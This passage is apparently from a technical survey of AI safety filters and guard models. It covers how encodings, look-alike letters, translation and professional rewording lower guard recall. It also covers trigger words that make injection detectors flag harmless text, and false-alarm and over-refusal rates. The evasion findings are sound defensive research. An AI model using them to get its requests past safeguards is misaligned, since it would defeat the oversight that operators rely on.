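The method based on word embeddings did worse than always answering "not coded". It used Word2Vec, an older technique that gives each word a single embedding whatever its context, so a word has the same embedding whether it is used as a code or in its ordinary sense. The embedding filters described earlier process the whole text and might do better. The test was also hard for the TF-IDF classifier, which could not simply learn the codes it would be tested on, because the researchers put all posts that shared a search keyword in the same set, either training or test.

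Descriptions of the kinds of code helped only if they were broad enough. With two older and narrower lists of categories, GPT-5.4 did slightly worse than with no list. Coverage matters partly because people combine methods, as in about 15% of the coded expressions in the collection. One example is a number that stands for initials.

Neither benchmark measures whether a text is harmful. The restaurant reviews are mostly honest complaints, and Firoozfar and colleagues point out that vulnerable people use codes to discuss sensitive subjects without losing their audience. A filter that blocked every coded text would block their texts too. It could instead send coded texts to a stronger classifier, as the first stage of a cascade does.

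### Undoing a known encoding

Firoozfar and colleagues distinguish codes that give words new meanings from formal encodings, which transform text by a fixed rule. A reader must learn the private sense of each code word separately. An encoding such as ROT13 applies one rule to every text, and reversing the rule restores the original exactly. A short program can therefore decode ROT13 without understanding the text, but it cannot do the same for a euphemism, because the word may have its ordinary sense in the next message.

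GPT-5.4's results fit this distinction. The model recognised 59% of posts that contained a formal encoding when given only a general instruction, and 95% when given descriptions of the 11 kinds. For reassigned words, recall rose only from 56% to 71%. The researchers chose the categories themselves, which may have favoured their descriptions. Still, learning that a class of rules exists plausibly helps more when the rules are systematic.

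Decoding matters even for filters that work on meaning. Ahmed and colleagues added their Base64 decoder because the embeddings of encoded prompts resemble those of harmless text. These embeddings reflect the encoded characters more than the message in them.

Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, describe a typical normaliser for smaller disguises. Take the harmless word "library", written with spaces, a digit, extra letters and Cyrillic versions of the letter "a":

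| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Disguised word | l 1 b r а а а r y |
| Replace look-alike letters with Latin ones | l 1 b r a a a r y |
| Join letters separated by spaces | l1braaary |
| Reduce repeated letters to one | l1brary |
| Turn digits used as letters back into letters | library |

The first two rows differ only in their look-alike letters. A keyword filter with "library" on its list would match only after the last step.

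Each step can also damage ordinary text. Reducing every double letter would turn "balloon" into "balon", and changing digits to letters would corrupt "200 mg" in the medicine shop example. Górski and colleagues therefore leave numbers, email addresses and web addresses unchanged.

They tested the normaliser on their classifier for Polish, a model with 124 million parameters that assigns five separate labels, such as "crime" and "self-harm". They altered 520 harmful prompts in six ways and counted how many of the labels changed:

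| Alteration | Labels changed, no normaliser | Labels changed, with normaliser |
|---|---|---|
| Look-alike letters | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Digits for letters | 7.1% | 2.4% |
| Inserted spaces | 10.0% | 2.4% |
| Repeated letters | 14.6% | 3.0% |
| Removed accents | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Several at once | 12.4% | 7.8% |
| Average | 8.7% | 3.0% |

These rates are percentages of labels, not prompts. Each prompt has five labels, so an average of 8.7% could mean that anywhere from 9% to 44% of prompts had at least one changed label. The normaliser does not restore missing accents, because that would involve guessing and the classifier already performed well without them.

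The results also overstate how well the method works, as Górski and colleagues acknowledge, because the normaliser reverses rules that they had applied themselves. The classifier had also been trained on three of the six alterations. A stable label can also be wrong. At the same thresholds, the classifier flagged 85.5% of the acceptable posts in BAN-PL, a Polish collection labelled by moderation decisions.

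Developers can also train a guard model on encoded text instead of decoding it. *DecipherGuard* (2025) does both, adding a decoding step to Llama Guard and training the model further to catch jailbreaks.

A guard model trained on one encoding may still miss harmful requests written in a close variant of it. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) describes a guard model trained partly on Russian text typed with the wrong keyboard layout. The developers' test encoded a handful of letters differently from the training data, and an early build missed 67.5% of the harmful requests written that way. After they aligned the two encodings and rebalanced the training data, the miss rate fell to 12.5%. They warn that this was not a controlled comparison, since the two builds also differed in other ways.

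The final build missed harmful requests most often when they were rewritten in an informal style it had not been trained on, failing to catch 30.7% of them, more than for any encoding tested. Encodings are easier to learn because they are more regular than casual rewording, even though they look more alarming.

Even after the training, the guard flagged 13.9% of harmless requests with similar alterations, compared with 1.6% of unaltered ones. Someone who types with the wrong keyboard layout by mistake, or pastes text with damaged characters, is therefore much more likely to trigger a false alarm.

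A guard model that misses an encoded request may be unable to decode it, or may decode it and still not flag it. *Unread or Unenforced?* (2026) tries to separate these failures by checking whether the underlying model can write out the plain text. A decoding step would help with the first failure, but the second needs different training.

*The Framing Gap* (2026) concludes that its normalising filter for AI agents stops only the encodings it was written to undo, and tests of attacks support the same conclusion about such filters in general. Developers can keep adding rules, but users can always invent new encodings. The filter could also block any text it fails to decode, but it would then block people who paste in data files or unfamiliar program code.

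*The Framing Gap* recommends another approach when the operator wants to keep a known secret, such as a password, inside the system. The system marks the secret when it enters and blocks any output derived from it, in whatever form. This avoids decoding, but it works only when the operator knows in advance what to protect, so it would not help with a harmful answer that the model composes from its general knowledge.

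### Translating the user's request

Translation also follows rules, but a short program can't reverse them, so a filter has to handle each language separately. Demirkiran and Ernstberger measured how much the language of a request affects guard models for AI agents. Before an agent takes an action, such as sending an email or a payment, the guard receives the user's request, the history of the task and the proposed action, and decides whether to block the action. They tested 19 guards on 1,220 such steps, 352 of which were unsafe. They translated the 58 different requests into German, French, Turkish, Swahili and Amharic, and left the history and the proposed action unchanged.

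To allow for random variation, they subtracted each guard's flip rate under the placebo, which changed only spaces. The average flip rates that remained, in percentage points, were:

| Language | Five small general models | Four purpose-built agent guards | All nine | Larger open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.7 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| German | 1.1 | 3.4 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Turkish | 2.0 | 4.3 | 3.1 | 1.6 |
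| Swahili | 2.5 | 6.4 | 4.2 | 1.0 |
| Amharic | 3.0 | 6.2 | 4.4 | 2.1 |

The first three columns of figures cover guards with fewer than 13 billion parameters. The study tested only two of the larger open models in Swahili and Amharic, so the last column is less reliable for those languages. The effect was generally larger for languages with less text available for training. Amharic also has its own script, and the study could not separate the effect of the script from that of scarce training data.

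The guards built for agents changed their verdicts most. ShieldAgent, with 7 billion parameters, changed 12.1% of its verdicts in Swahili, compared with 1.6% under the placebo. These guards' documented training data and prompts are in English, which may explain why they were less stable than general models of the same size.

The kind of error tended to depend on the guard's size. In guards with at least 12 billion parameters, every statistically significant change was in the false-positive rate, and the large changes were all increases. Nemotron 3.5, with 30 billion parameters, blocked 4.7 percentage points more of the safe steps in German than in English, and 5.0 points more in Amharic. Recall fell significantly only in guards with fewer than 10 billion parameters. The largest drop was in Nemotron Nano 9B, which caught 54% of unsafe steps in English and 7.4 points fewer in Amharic.

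A Turkish or Amharic speaker could find that one guard keeps interrupting harmless work while another lets more attacks through. A guard's size only roughly predicts which will happen. TS-Guard has 7.6 billion parameters but blocked more safe steps in German, Turkish and Amharic than in English. ShieldAgent's false-positive rate was 44% in English and 4 to 8 points lower in every other language.

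The strongest guards' results hardly changed. Claude Sonnet 5, which was tested in three of the languages, and Gemini 3.8 Flash, which was tested in all five, had no significant change in recall or false-positive rate. GLM 5.2 had one significant change, a 1.1-point fall in its false-positive rate in French.

Gemini's verdicts were stable because the history and the proposed action were enough for it to decide. When Demirkiran and Ernstberger removed the user's request, its verdict did not change in any of the 3,660 comparisons (three runs of the 1,220 steps). The result therefore does not measure how well Gemini understands a request in Swahili. A different test might include actions whose safety depends on the request.

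For some requests, the blocking rate also changed far more than the average. For one request in Turkish, to recommend a hotel in Paris, TS-Guard went from blocking 12% of the steps to 92%. Long requests with numbered tasks caused many of the other large changes. Since all 1,220 steps came from only 58 requests, a few unusual requests could shift the results, and Demirkiran and Ernstberger warn that their margins of error are probably too narrow.

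Part of the effect may come from the experiment's design. The agent's notes often restated the original request in English, so after the request was translated, the guard received the request in one language and the restatement in another. Verdicts from several guards, including TS-Guard and Claude Sonnet 5, changed more often at these steps, which suggests that the language mismatch itself affected them. The mismatch would not occur if the agent took notes in the user's language. Verdicts from other guards changed more often at steps without a restatement, possibly because a foreign language alone made those guards more likely to flag a step.

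No one on the team could read Swahili or Amharic, so the researchers checked those requests using two language models and translations back into English. Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote all the translations and was also one of the guards, which may have favoured it. This probably made little difference, because its verdicts were identical without any request.

### Why English rewording changed so little

As a control, Demirkiran and Ernstberger reworded the requests in English in six ways, including typing errors, a casual style and a paraphrase written by a person. On average across these rewordings, each general guard's flip rate was at most 1.4 points above its placebo rate. This seems to conflict with what Pinneri and Louizos found. In their experiments, about half the answers that a typical guard model had confidently classified as unsafe had a paraphrase that it classified as safe. The two studies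 differ in what they measured, which texts they changed and which guards they used.

Pinneri and Louizos counted an answer as flipped if any paraphrase in a set changed the verdict. Demirkiran and Ernstberger compared one rewording at a time with the original and then subtracted the placebo rate. This alone can make a large difference. Nemotron 3 Nano 4B, one of the general guards that reached 1.4 points, changed about 5.1% of its verdicts per rewording before the subtraction. If each rewording of a step had an independent 5.1% chance of a flip, the chance of at least one flip among 15 would be

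1 − (1 − 0.051)¹⁵ ≈ 54%

The true figure would be lower because real flips are not independent, but the same guard could still look very stable by one measure and very unstable by the other.

The one-half figure also covers only answers that the guards had confidently called unsafe. Verdicts on the far more numerous safe answers rarely changed, so an average over all answers would have been much closer to the second study's result.

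In the earlier study, the paraphrased answer was the whole text to be judged. The agent study changed only the request. The proposed action stayed the same, and the history often repeated what the user wanted, so a guard could ignore the rewording and still reach the right verdict, as Gemini did. The small effect therefore does not show that these guards would recognise a rewritten harmful text. Karne changed the harmful text itself, and recall fell by 2 to 17 points even when the aim stayed explicit.

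The studies also tested different kinds of guards. Pinneri and Louizos used specialised safety classifiers with 1 to 9 billion parameters, while most of the guards in the agent study were newer general-purpose models, some of them much larger. Within the agent study, specialised guards were also less stable than general-purpose ones. Flip rates under rewording exceeded placebo rates by 3.5 points for ShieldAgent and 1.8 points for AgentDoG, both specialised guards. No experiment has tested both groups of guards on the same texts with the same measures, so it is unclear how much each difference contributes.

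An average of 1.4 points can also hide changes that matter to users. A polite, wordy style lowered the false-positive rate of Nemotron 3 Nano 4B by 4.8 points but raised that of Qwen 3.5 9B by 3.0. Subtracting the placebo can hide instability. The model gpt-oss-120b changed 12.7% of its verdicts when only the spaces changed, so its adjusted figure of 0.6 points means that rewording added little to that rate. Even so, every guard whose verdicts changed at all changed more of them under translation than under English rewording.

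### Translating the harmful text itself

When the harmful text itself is in another language, the filter has to recognise harm in that language. How hard this is depends on the harmless texts used for comparison. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026) trained an activation probe on English and tested it on translated prompts. The table gives the probe's score for separating harmful prompts from harmless ones, where 1 is perfect. The easy harmless prompts were ordinary instructions, and the difficult ones resembled harmful requests.

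| Language | Easy harmless prompts | Difficult harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| Spanish | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 |

On easy comparisons, the probe appears to work almost equally well in every language. Results on difficult ones suggest that in Swahili, Telugu and Amharic it mostly detected the topic and was much worse at detecting whether the request was harmful. The pattern was similar in a second family of models.

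Models' own refusals, tested without any filter, fail in the same two ways as the agent guards. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) gave two models the same prompts in English and 11 other languages. Llama 3.1 8B refused 97.5% of unsafe prompts in English but 69.5% in Turkish. Qwen2.5 7B refused unsafe prompts at about the same rate in all the languages, but it refused 6.4% of safe prompts in English and between 13.0% and 23.7% in the others.

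Translation doesn't always weaken a safeguard, however. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested 61 configurations of commercial models in 10 languages and found that 22 configurations were more vulnerable in English than in languages with little training data. They traced some of the most extreme results to severe mistranslations.

Translated tests can also miss how people actually write in a language. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *BabelSafe*, had language models write requests directly in each of 13 language settings, based on local regulations. They then made the harmful requests sound like professional or bureaucratic inquiries with the same aim. Recall fell sharply for nearly every existing guard:

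| Guard model | Recall, original requests | Recall, professional wording |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 94% | 72% |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 67% | 21% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 44% | 4% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 34% | 3% |

The test combines several difficulties. Its 13 settings include English, and its rules come from regulations that most of these guards were not trained on. Zhao and colleagues gave gpt-oss-safeguard the relevant rule with each request, which probably accounts for part of its lead. The drop from the first column to the second comes more from the indirect wording than from the language, since both versions were in the same languages. Karne found a similar result in English, where Llama Guard 3 caught only 15% of indirect requests.

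Good results in English can therefore mislead an operator who serves other languages. *UbuntuGuard* (2026) tested several families of guards on African languages, and all scored highest in English. *HaloGuard 1.0* attributes such gaps to training that never covered the boundary between harmful and harmless text in the other languages. Its developers found that translating only the harmful training examples made the guard flag harmless sentences in Chinese. Karne's guard similarly flagged harmless indirect requests when only the harmful examples in its training data were indirect.

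An operator without a good classifier for a language can normalise text by translating it into English before classifying it. *Translate, then Detect* (2025) found that this worked better than classifying toxic text directly in 13 of 16 languages when no classifier trained for the particular language was available. But translation, unlike decoding ROT13, introduces errors. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) warns that it can obscure toxic content or add some that wasn't in the original, especially with dialects and mixed-language text.

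The method is weakest when someone combines another language with a private code. A filter that translated the coded restaurant review literally would have to classify the words "newspaper eat". The clue was how the Chinese sounded, so no English classifier could recover it from the translation.

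## Experiments on harmless text with alarming words

Harmless text can contain the words a filter might look for, just as a harmful paraphrase can avoid them. For example, a keyword filter with "kill" on its list blocks, by design, a question about how to kill a mosquito. A trained classifier is supposed to do better, but some also react to single words.

### How a classifier learns a trigger word

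Training rewards a classifier for matching the labels on its examples, whatever it uses to do so. Suppose a developer collects 1,000 prompt injections and 10,000 harmless texts, and the word "ignore" occurs in 600 of the injections but only 20 of the harmless texts. A classifier that works from word counts can then add

log((600 / 1,000) / (20 / 10,000)) = log(300) ≈ 5.7

to the log-odds of every text that contains the word. A text that would otherwise have log-odds of −3, a 5% probability of being an attack, moves to 2.7, or 94%. "Ignore" has become a trigger word, one that makes the classifier flag harmless texts.

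The shortcut works well on the training data, where 97% of the texts with "ignore" are attacks. If only one text in 10,000 were an attack, as could happen in real traffic, about 3% of the texts with "ignore" would be attacks.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, argue that a classifier learns such a shortcut when a surface feature carries much more information about the label than the writer's intent does. This can't be literally true if the labels are correct, because intent then determines the label completely. A likelier reason is that a word is much easier to learn than an intention. Once the classifier has learned the word, it makes few errors on the training data, so further training changes it little.

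Shire and Kim trained a TF-IDF classifier to detect injections, in which "tool", "internal", "disregard" and "system" all had weights above 5. The classifier gave a 0.85 probability of injection to a harmless request for help with instructions that would make a legal research assistant harder to attack.

Larger classifiers have no such list of weights, but researchers can remove a word and see whether the verdict changes. Li and colleagues did this with 113 harmless prompts that each contained three trigger words:

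| Injection detector | Flagged with trigger words | Flagged without them |
|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| Lakera Guard | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| FMOPS | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 87.6% | 86.7% |

The trigger words account for more than half of ProtectAI's false alarms and most of Prompt Guard 2's, but almost none of Deepset's. Deepset flagged 66% of ordinary harmless prompts, so its false alarms extend well beyond prompts with trigger words. Li and colleagues report that a single trigger word raises refusals by up to 50%, but for these detectors that figure comes from comparing two different sets of prompts, one with three trigger words in each prompt. The removal test is better evidence, and its largest effect is 30 percentage points.

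### The NotInject test

Those 113 prompts belong to NotInject, a test that Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, built in three steps:

1. They ranked words by frequency in a collection of attacks and in a collection of harmless texts, and picked those that ranked much higher among the attacks.
2. A language model and three people with security expertise discarded irrelevant words, which left 113.
3. GPT-4o-mini wrote 339 harmless prompts, 113 each with one, two and three trigger words. The researchers then checked them by hand.

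The NotInject prompts are all harmless, so every flag is a false alarm. ProtectAI v2 flagged 24% of the prompts with one trigger word, 52% of those with two and 54% of those with three. The first version of Prompt Guard flagged at least 97% of each group, but it flagged 93% of harmless prompts from another collection too, so its NotInject result is little evidence that trigger words caused the false alarms.

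The groups differ in subject matter as well as in the number of trigger words. Everyday questions make up 58 of the 113 prompts with one trigger word but only 19 of those with three, which include more technical questions. Subject matter may therefore explain some of any increase.

*Safety Reconstructed* gives results for more recent guard models:

| Guard model | One trigger word | Two | Three |
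|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 1.8% | 5.3% | 10.6% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0% | 0.9% | 3.5% |
| WildGuard | 0.9% | 0.9% | 2.7% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0% | 0% | 2.7% |
| NemoGuard | 0% | 0% | 1.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0% | 0% | 0.9% |
| ShieldGemma | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LLaDA-Guard | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Only Granite Guardian shows a clear increase, from 2 prompts to 12. No other guard model flagged more than four prompts in any group. A filter that scored zero may still produce false positives, because one that wrongly flags 0.9% of such prompts on average would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 339.

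These guard models probably did better than the injection detectors because their developers trained them mainly to recognise harms such as violence and hate speech. "Ignore" is not especially common in such texts, so NotInject tests the guard models on words that trigger a different kind of filter.

In *CAPTURE*, Kholkar and Ahuja (2025) placed NotInject's trigger words in harmless requests to six kinds of assistant. ProtectAI v2 wrongly flagged 27% of the requests to a Python coding assistant and 82% of those to a travel assistant. GPT-4o, which had written the requests, flagged between 3% and 13%.

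Some of the study's other figures are probably wrong. InjecGuard, the detector that Li and Liu had trained to avoid trigger-word errors, missed at least 98% of attacks and flagged at least 98% of harmless requests in five of the six settings. Swapping its two labels would make it almost perfect in those settings, so its output may have been misread. FMOPS flagged nothing, although it had flagged 94% of NotInject in Li and Liu's tests.

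### Words that alarm guard models

PHTest is a closer match for what guard models learn to detect. Its harmless prompts contain words that look dangerous, as in the question about the mosquito. *Safety Reconstructed* measured how many of them each guard model flagged, and how well the same models detected harm on six other test sets. The second measure is F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of flags that are correct:

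F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Guard model | Harmless PHTest prompts flagged | Average F1 on other tests |
|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 2B | 72.1% | 70.1% |
| Granite Guardian 5B | 26.7% | 82.3% |
| WildGuard | 23.0% | 84.8% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 19.8% | 82.8% |
| LLaDA-Guard | 12.1% | 84.9% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 6.8% | 75.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 5.2% | 78.1% |
| ShieldGemma 27B | 2.0% | 35.7% |

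WildGuard flagged fewer than 3% of the prompts in each NotInject group but 23% of PHTest. A guard model can therefore appear insensitive to trigger words if the test doesn't include the ones it reacts to. ShieldGemma has a low false-positive rate but also a low F1, which suggests that it flags too few prompts of any kind at its standard threshold.

XSTest, an older collection, mixes alarming but harmless prompts with unsafe ones. WildGuard had the highest F1 on XSTest, 94.6%, so a good score there did not guarantee few false alarms on PHTest. Public tests can also end up in training data. Li and Liu, for example, included 450 XSTest prompts in InjecGuard's training data.

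*Safety Reconstructed* also used XSTest to find the point in a prompt at which the guard models reach a classification. The experiment revealed each prompt from left to right, a tenth at a time. The scores of many guard models jumped from low to nearly certain when a fragment such as "credit card details" appeared. Such a jump is not always an error, since one phrase can make a request harmful, but it means that the words around the phrase have little influence on the classification.

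Alarming words in a request can also affect a guard's verdict on a harmless answer. The researchers paired each of 250 safe answers with a safe request and then with an unsafe one. Qwen3Guard's flag rate for the answers was 42 percentage points higher with the unsafe requests, and WildGuard's was 31 points higher. ShieldGemma's rate did not change, because it uses a separate template for judging answers.

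LLaDA-Guard, the model that *Safety Reconstructed* introduces, tries to avoid shortcuts by scoring the whole text. It estimates how probable the text would be under each label:

s = log P(text | unsafe) − log P(text | safe)

Every word affects both probabilities, so a single alarming word should matter less. LLaDA-Guard's low false-positive rates fit this explanation, but the other guard models also differ from it in size and training data. The score improved detection compared with an ordinary verdict from the same model. The researchers did not make that comparison on PHTest or NotInject, so it does not show whether the scoring method reduces these false alarms.

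### What retraining fixes and what it costs

Developers can weaken a shortcut by adding harmless texts that contain the trigger word. In the invented training set, 600 more harmless texts with "ignore" would reduce the word's weight from 5.7 to 2.3. The text that scored 94% would then score 34%. The smaller weight also lowers the score of every real attack that contains the word, so this kind of retraining can reduce recall.

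Hashmi, Patel and Yin (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling*, added NotInject examples to the training data of a TF-IDF classifier. The share of NotInject prompts it flagged fell from 65.2% to 0.6%. Its F1 on BIPIA, a collection of injections hidden in emails, web pages and other material, fell from 0.770 to 0.730. The two NotInject percentages match 221 and 2 of all 339 prompts, so the test may have included some prompts that the classifier had trained on.

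Li and Liu fixed their detector without using NotInject. They gave it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so each one it flagged pointed to a shortcut. GPT-4o-mini then wrote harmless sentences containing those tokens, and the researchers retrained the detector from the beginning with the sentences added:

| Harmless sentences added | NotInject prompts flagged | Attacks caught |
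|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.7% | 76.0% |
| 500 | 25.4% | 80.6% |
| 1,000 | 12.7% | 77.4% |
| 2,000 | 7.4% | 71.1% |

The first 1,000 sentences cut false alarms by almost two thirds without reducing recall. The next 1,000 cut them further, but recall fell by six percentage points. An established method for removing shortcuts did worse, reducing the false-alarm rate on NotInject to 13.3% but lowering recall from 76.0% to 65.5%. Karne's experiment on indirect wording showed a similar trade-off.

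Training a detector on harmless texts that resemble attacks may not reduce its false positives on other harmless texts. Shire and Kim tested this with 1,472 harmless prompts, most of them about security or the workings of language models. They wrote 600 of these to resemble attacks and selected the other 872 by topic from public collections. They then added to the training data 419 harmless texts similar to the prompts they had written. Their strongest detector's false-positive rate fell from 48.1% to 0.1% on the prompts they had written, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on the public prompts. A second detector's rate fell from 48.4% to 1.2% on the written prompts, but only from 46.1% to 39.0% on the public ones.

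Retraining did not make either detector worse at the ordinary test, but the false alarms it fixed were mostly on prompts like those the researchers had added. Varying the number of added texts between 100 and 419 made no consistent difference to results on the public prompts. Shire and Kim did not try adding texts that resembled the public prompts, which might have helped more.

Kholkar and Ahuja's retrained detector flagged at most 2% of harmless requests in the three settings they trained it for, but 21% of NotInject prompts, even though its training data included NotInject's trigger words.

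Raising the threshold would not have solved the problem for Shire and Kim's strongest detector, because many of its false positives had high scores. In one training run, it gave 32% of the difficult harmless prompts a probability of at least 0.9. Even at the best threshold that kept F1 at 0.95 or higher on the ordinary test, it flagged an average of 23% of the public prompts.

Single words explain only part of this. The detector flagged 59% of public prompts that contained phrases such as "act as" or a direct command to run something, and 25% of public prompts that did not. Developers who removed only trigger words would miss shortcuts based on how people phrase instructions.

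### What a word list removes

Shire and Kim also tested a fixed list of keywords and regular expressions. It produced no false alarms on the ordinary test, but it flagged 22.9% of the difficult harmless prompts, which discuss attacks, and caught only 3.5% of actual attacks. The trained detectors flagged 38% to 47% of the difficult prompts but caught nearly all the attacks in the ordinary test.

A larger example comes from C4, a collection of web pages for training language models. Its creators removed every page that contained a word from a list of "bad" words originally compiled for search suggestions. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) sorted 100,000 of the removed pages into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Other groups were about medicine, science, law or politics. Not all of the remaining 69% were removed by mistake, since a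 page about politics can also be abusive.

The researchers read a sample of 50 removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay". Among these, 22% of the pages with "lesbian" and 36% of those with "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Some were about same-sex marriage.

The list also removed 42% of pages that a statistical model classified as African American English and 32% of those it classified as Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% for White-aligned English. Nobody labelled all the pages, so the false-positive rates are unknown. Still, the same word can be an insult from one speaker and a friendly term from another, and matching words against a list can't distinguish the two uses.

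Removal rates for web pages would overestimate those for chat messages, because a longer text has more chances to contain a listed word. If every word of ordinary text had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of being on the list, the filter would block 9.5% of 1,000-word pages but only 0.2% of 20-word messages. A keyword filter is therefore likely to cause many more false alarms on long answers or uploaded documents than on short questions.

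### False alarms when harm is rare

Suppose 10 of a million exchanges are harmful and a filter has 95% recall. It catches 9.5 of the 10 on average, and its false-positive rate determines how many harmless exchanges it flags along with them:

| False-positive rate | False alarms | Harmful exchanges caught | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | 3,800 | 9.5 | 0.25% |
| 0.05% | 500 | 9.5 | 1.9% |
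| 0.001% | 10 | 9.5 | 49% |

If π is the share of exchanges that are harmful, r the recall and f the false-positive rate, the last column is

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

Even at a false-positive rate of 0.05%, about 98% of flags are wrong. Shire and Kim calculated the same effect for their strongest detector, whose precision would be 89% if one text in ten were an attack, 43% if one in 100 were, and 7% if one in 1,000 were. A test set in which half the texts are harmful therefore makes a filter's flags look far more reliable than they would be in use.

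Alarming words can cause most of a filter's false alarms even if few harmless exchanges contain them. Suppose 1% of harmless exchanges contain such words, and the filter flags 20% of those but only 0.01% of the rest. In a million harmless exchanges, it would flag about 2,000 with alarming words and 100 without. A nurse or a security teacher who regularly uses these words could have one in five of the messages containing them blocked, even though the overall false-alarm rate of 0.21% might look acceptable.

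An operator who lowers the threshold must weigh extra catches against extra refusals. If a lower threshold raised recall from 80% to 95% and the false-positive rate from 0.05% to 0.38%, the filter would catch 1.5 more harmful exchanges per million and refuse 3,300 more harmless ones. That is 2,200 extra refusals for each extra catch, which may be worthwhile to block help with a biological weapon but hardly to block rude language. Operators also need large samples to set such thresholds, because at a false-positive rate of 0.05%, a test on 10,000 harmless texts would produce only five false alarms on average.

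Low precision matters even more when a flag leads to a penalty worse than a blocked answer. An operator who suspended accounts after a single flag would nearly always suspend the wrong person. Waiting for several flags would not solve this, because some users trigger more false alarms than others. Someone who sends 20 harmless messages about security to a filter that flags 30% of such messages would get six flags on average.

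Operators can instead have a person or a stronger classifier review each flag before acting on it. At two minutes per flag, a person would need 17 hours to review the flags from a million exchanges at a false-positive rate of 0.05%, and 127 hours at 0.38%.

A second classifier is cheaper, but it helps much less if it has learned the same trigger words as the first filter. Suppose it confirms 90% of the 9.5 correct flags. If it also clears 99% of the 500 false alarms, 5 remain and 63% of the confirmed flags are correct. If it reacts to many of the same words as the first filter and clears only 70%, 150 remain and about 5% of the confirmed flags are correct.

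## Comparative tests of moderation services and guard models

Results from different papers are rarely comparable, because a filter's errors depend on the test texts as well as the filter. Several studies avoid this problem by testing multiple products on the same texts, though none covers every kind of filter.

### Commercial services on hate speech

In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) audited five commercial moderation services between March and August 2024, using about five million queries. One of them, Perspective, is a free service from a Google subsidiary that scores comments for toxicity. The table gives results for two of the four datasets they used. Civil Comments consists of long comments with explicit abuse, and SBIC focuses on implied prejudice.

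| Service | Civil Comments, recall | Civil Comments, false positives | SBIC, recall | SBIC, false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 92% | 8% | 75% | 13% |
| Google | 98% | 58% | 78% | 50% |
| Microsoft | 72% | 20% | 58% | 32% |
| OpenAI | 74% | 17% | 47% | 9% |
| Perspective | 79% | 3% | 45% | 22% |

Every service caught less of the implied hate speech, by 14 to 34 percentage points. This suggests that the services relied partly on explicit words, but the two collections contain different statements, so the gap does not measure the effect of rewording the same statement.

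Google's service had the highest recall on both collections, but it also flagged at least half of the harmless texts in each. Words for social groups seem to have triggered flags. In a third collection, ToxiGen, Google's service flagged 385 of 400 texts about Jewish people. Only 200 of the 400 were toxic, so it flagged at least 185 harmless ones.

Some of the misses came from the choice of threshold. Perspective caught only 25% of the hateful texts in ToxiGen, the lowest recall of any service whose figures are consistent, and flagged 1.2% of the harmless ones. But its AUROC of 0.83 was the second highest of the five services. A lower threshold would have caught many more hateful texts, but it would also have flagged more harmless ones.

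Some services let operators adjust the threshold only coarsely. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test of filters in Southeast Asian languages, had to convert several scoring systems to one scale. OpenAI's service returned a continuous score, Microsoft's a whole number from 0 to 7, and Google's Model Armor a whole number from 0 to 3. Because Model Armor has only four possible scores, an operator has very few thresholds to choose from and may find none that gives a false-positive rate near 1%.

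The audit is more than two years old, and it covers social media posts and comments rather than requests to a chatbot. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a more recent test of language models as moderators, found similar problems. One general-purpose model with few false positives did not flag a slur-free statement that disabled children should be kept out of public schools. The four specialised guard models all had lower false-positive rates than the general-purpose models' average of 33%, but their recall varied more and could be worse on harms outside their documented categories.

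### Services, classifiers and judges on the same prompts

Kumar and colleagues, who work for Enkrypt AI, tested several kinds of chatbot filters, including judges, which are general-purpose language models instructed to moderate. Enkrypt AI sells one of the services they tested.

Their results are F1 scores, which combine recall and precision, but recall can be recovered when a collection contains only harmful prompts. Every flag is then correct, so precision is 1 and

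F1 = 2r / (1 + r), which gives r = F1 / (2 − F1)

where r is recall. For a collection of only harmless prompts, the same formula gives the share that the filter passes. The table applies it to SAGE, a set of harmful prompts, and PHTest, the harmless prompts with alarming words. It assumes that each set has only one kind of prompt, as the paper's description suggests. One result supports this assumption: the formula gives a false-positive rate of 5.6% for Llama Guard on PHTest, close to the 5.2% that *Safety Reconstructed* reported for Llama Guard 3.

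| Filter | Kind | SAGE prompts caught | PHTest prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure | Service | 0.5% | 0% |
| OpenAI Moderation | Service | 72% | 19% |
| Amazon Bedrock | Service | 86% | 12% |
| Enkrypt AI | Service | 82% | 15% |
| Vijil | BERT-type injection detector | 88% | 27% |
| Llama Guard | Guard model | 81% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | Judge, simple instructions | 89% | 5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Judge, simple instructions | 96% | 23% |

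The GPT-4o judge did better than every service except Microsoft's on both measures, and Microsoft's avoided false alarms only because it flagged almost nothing. But GPT-4o was slower, taking about a second per prompt, compared with 0.2 seconds for Amazon's service and 0.05 for Enkrypt's. Claude took almost nine seconds per attack prompt when instructed to reason step by step.

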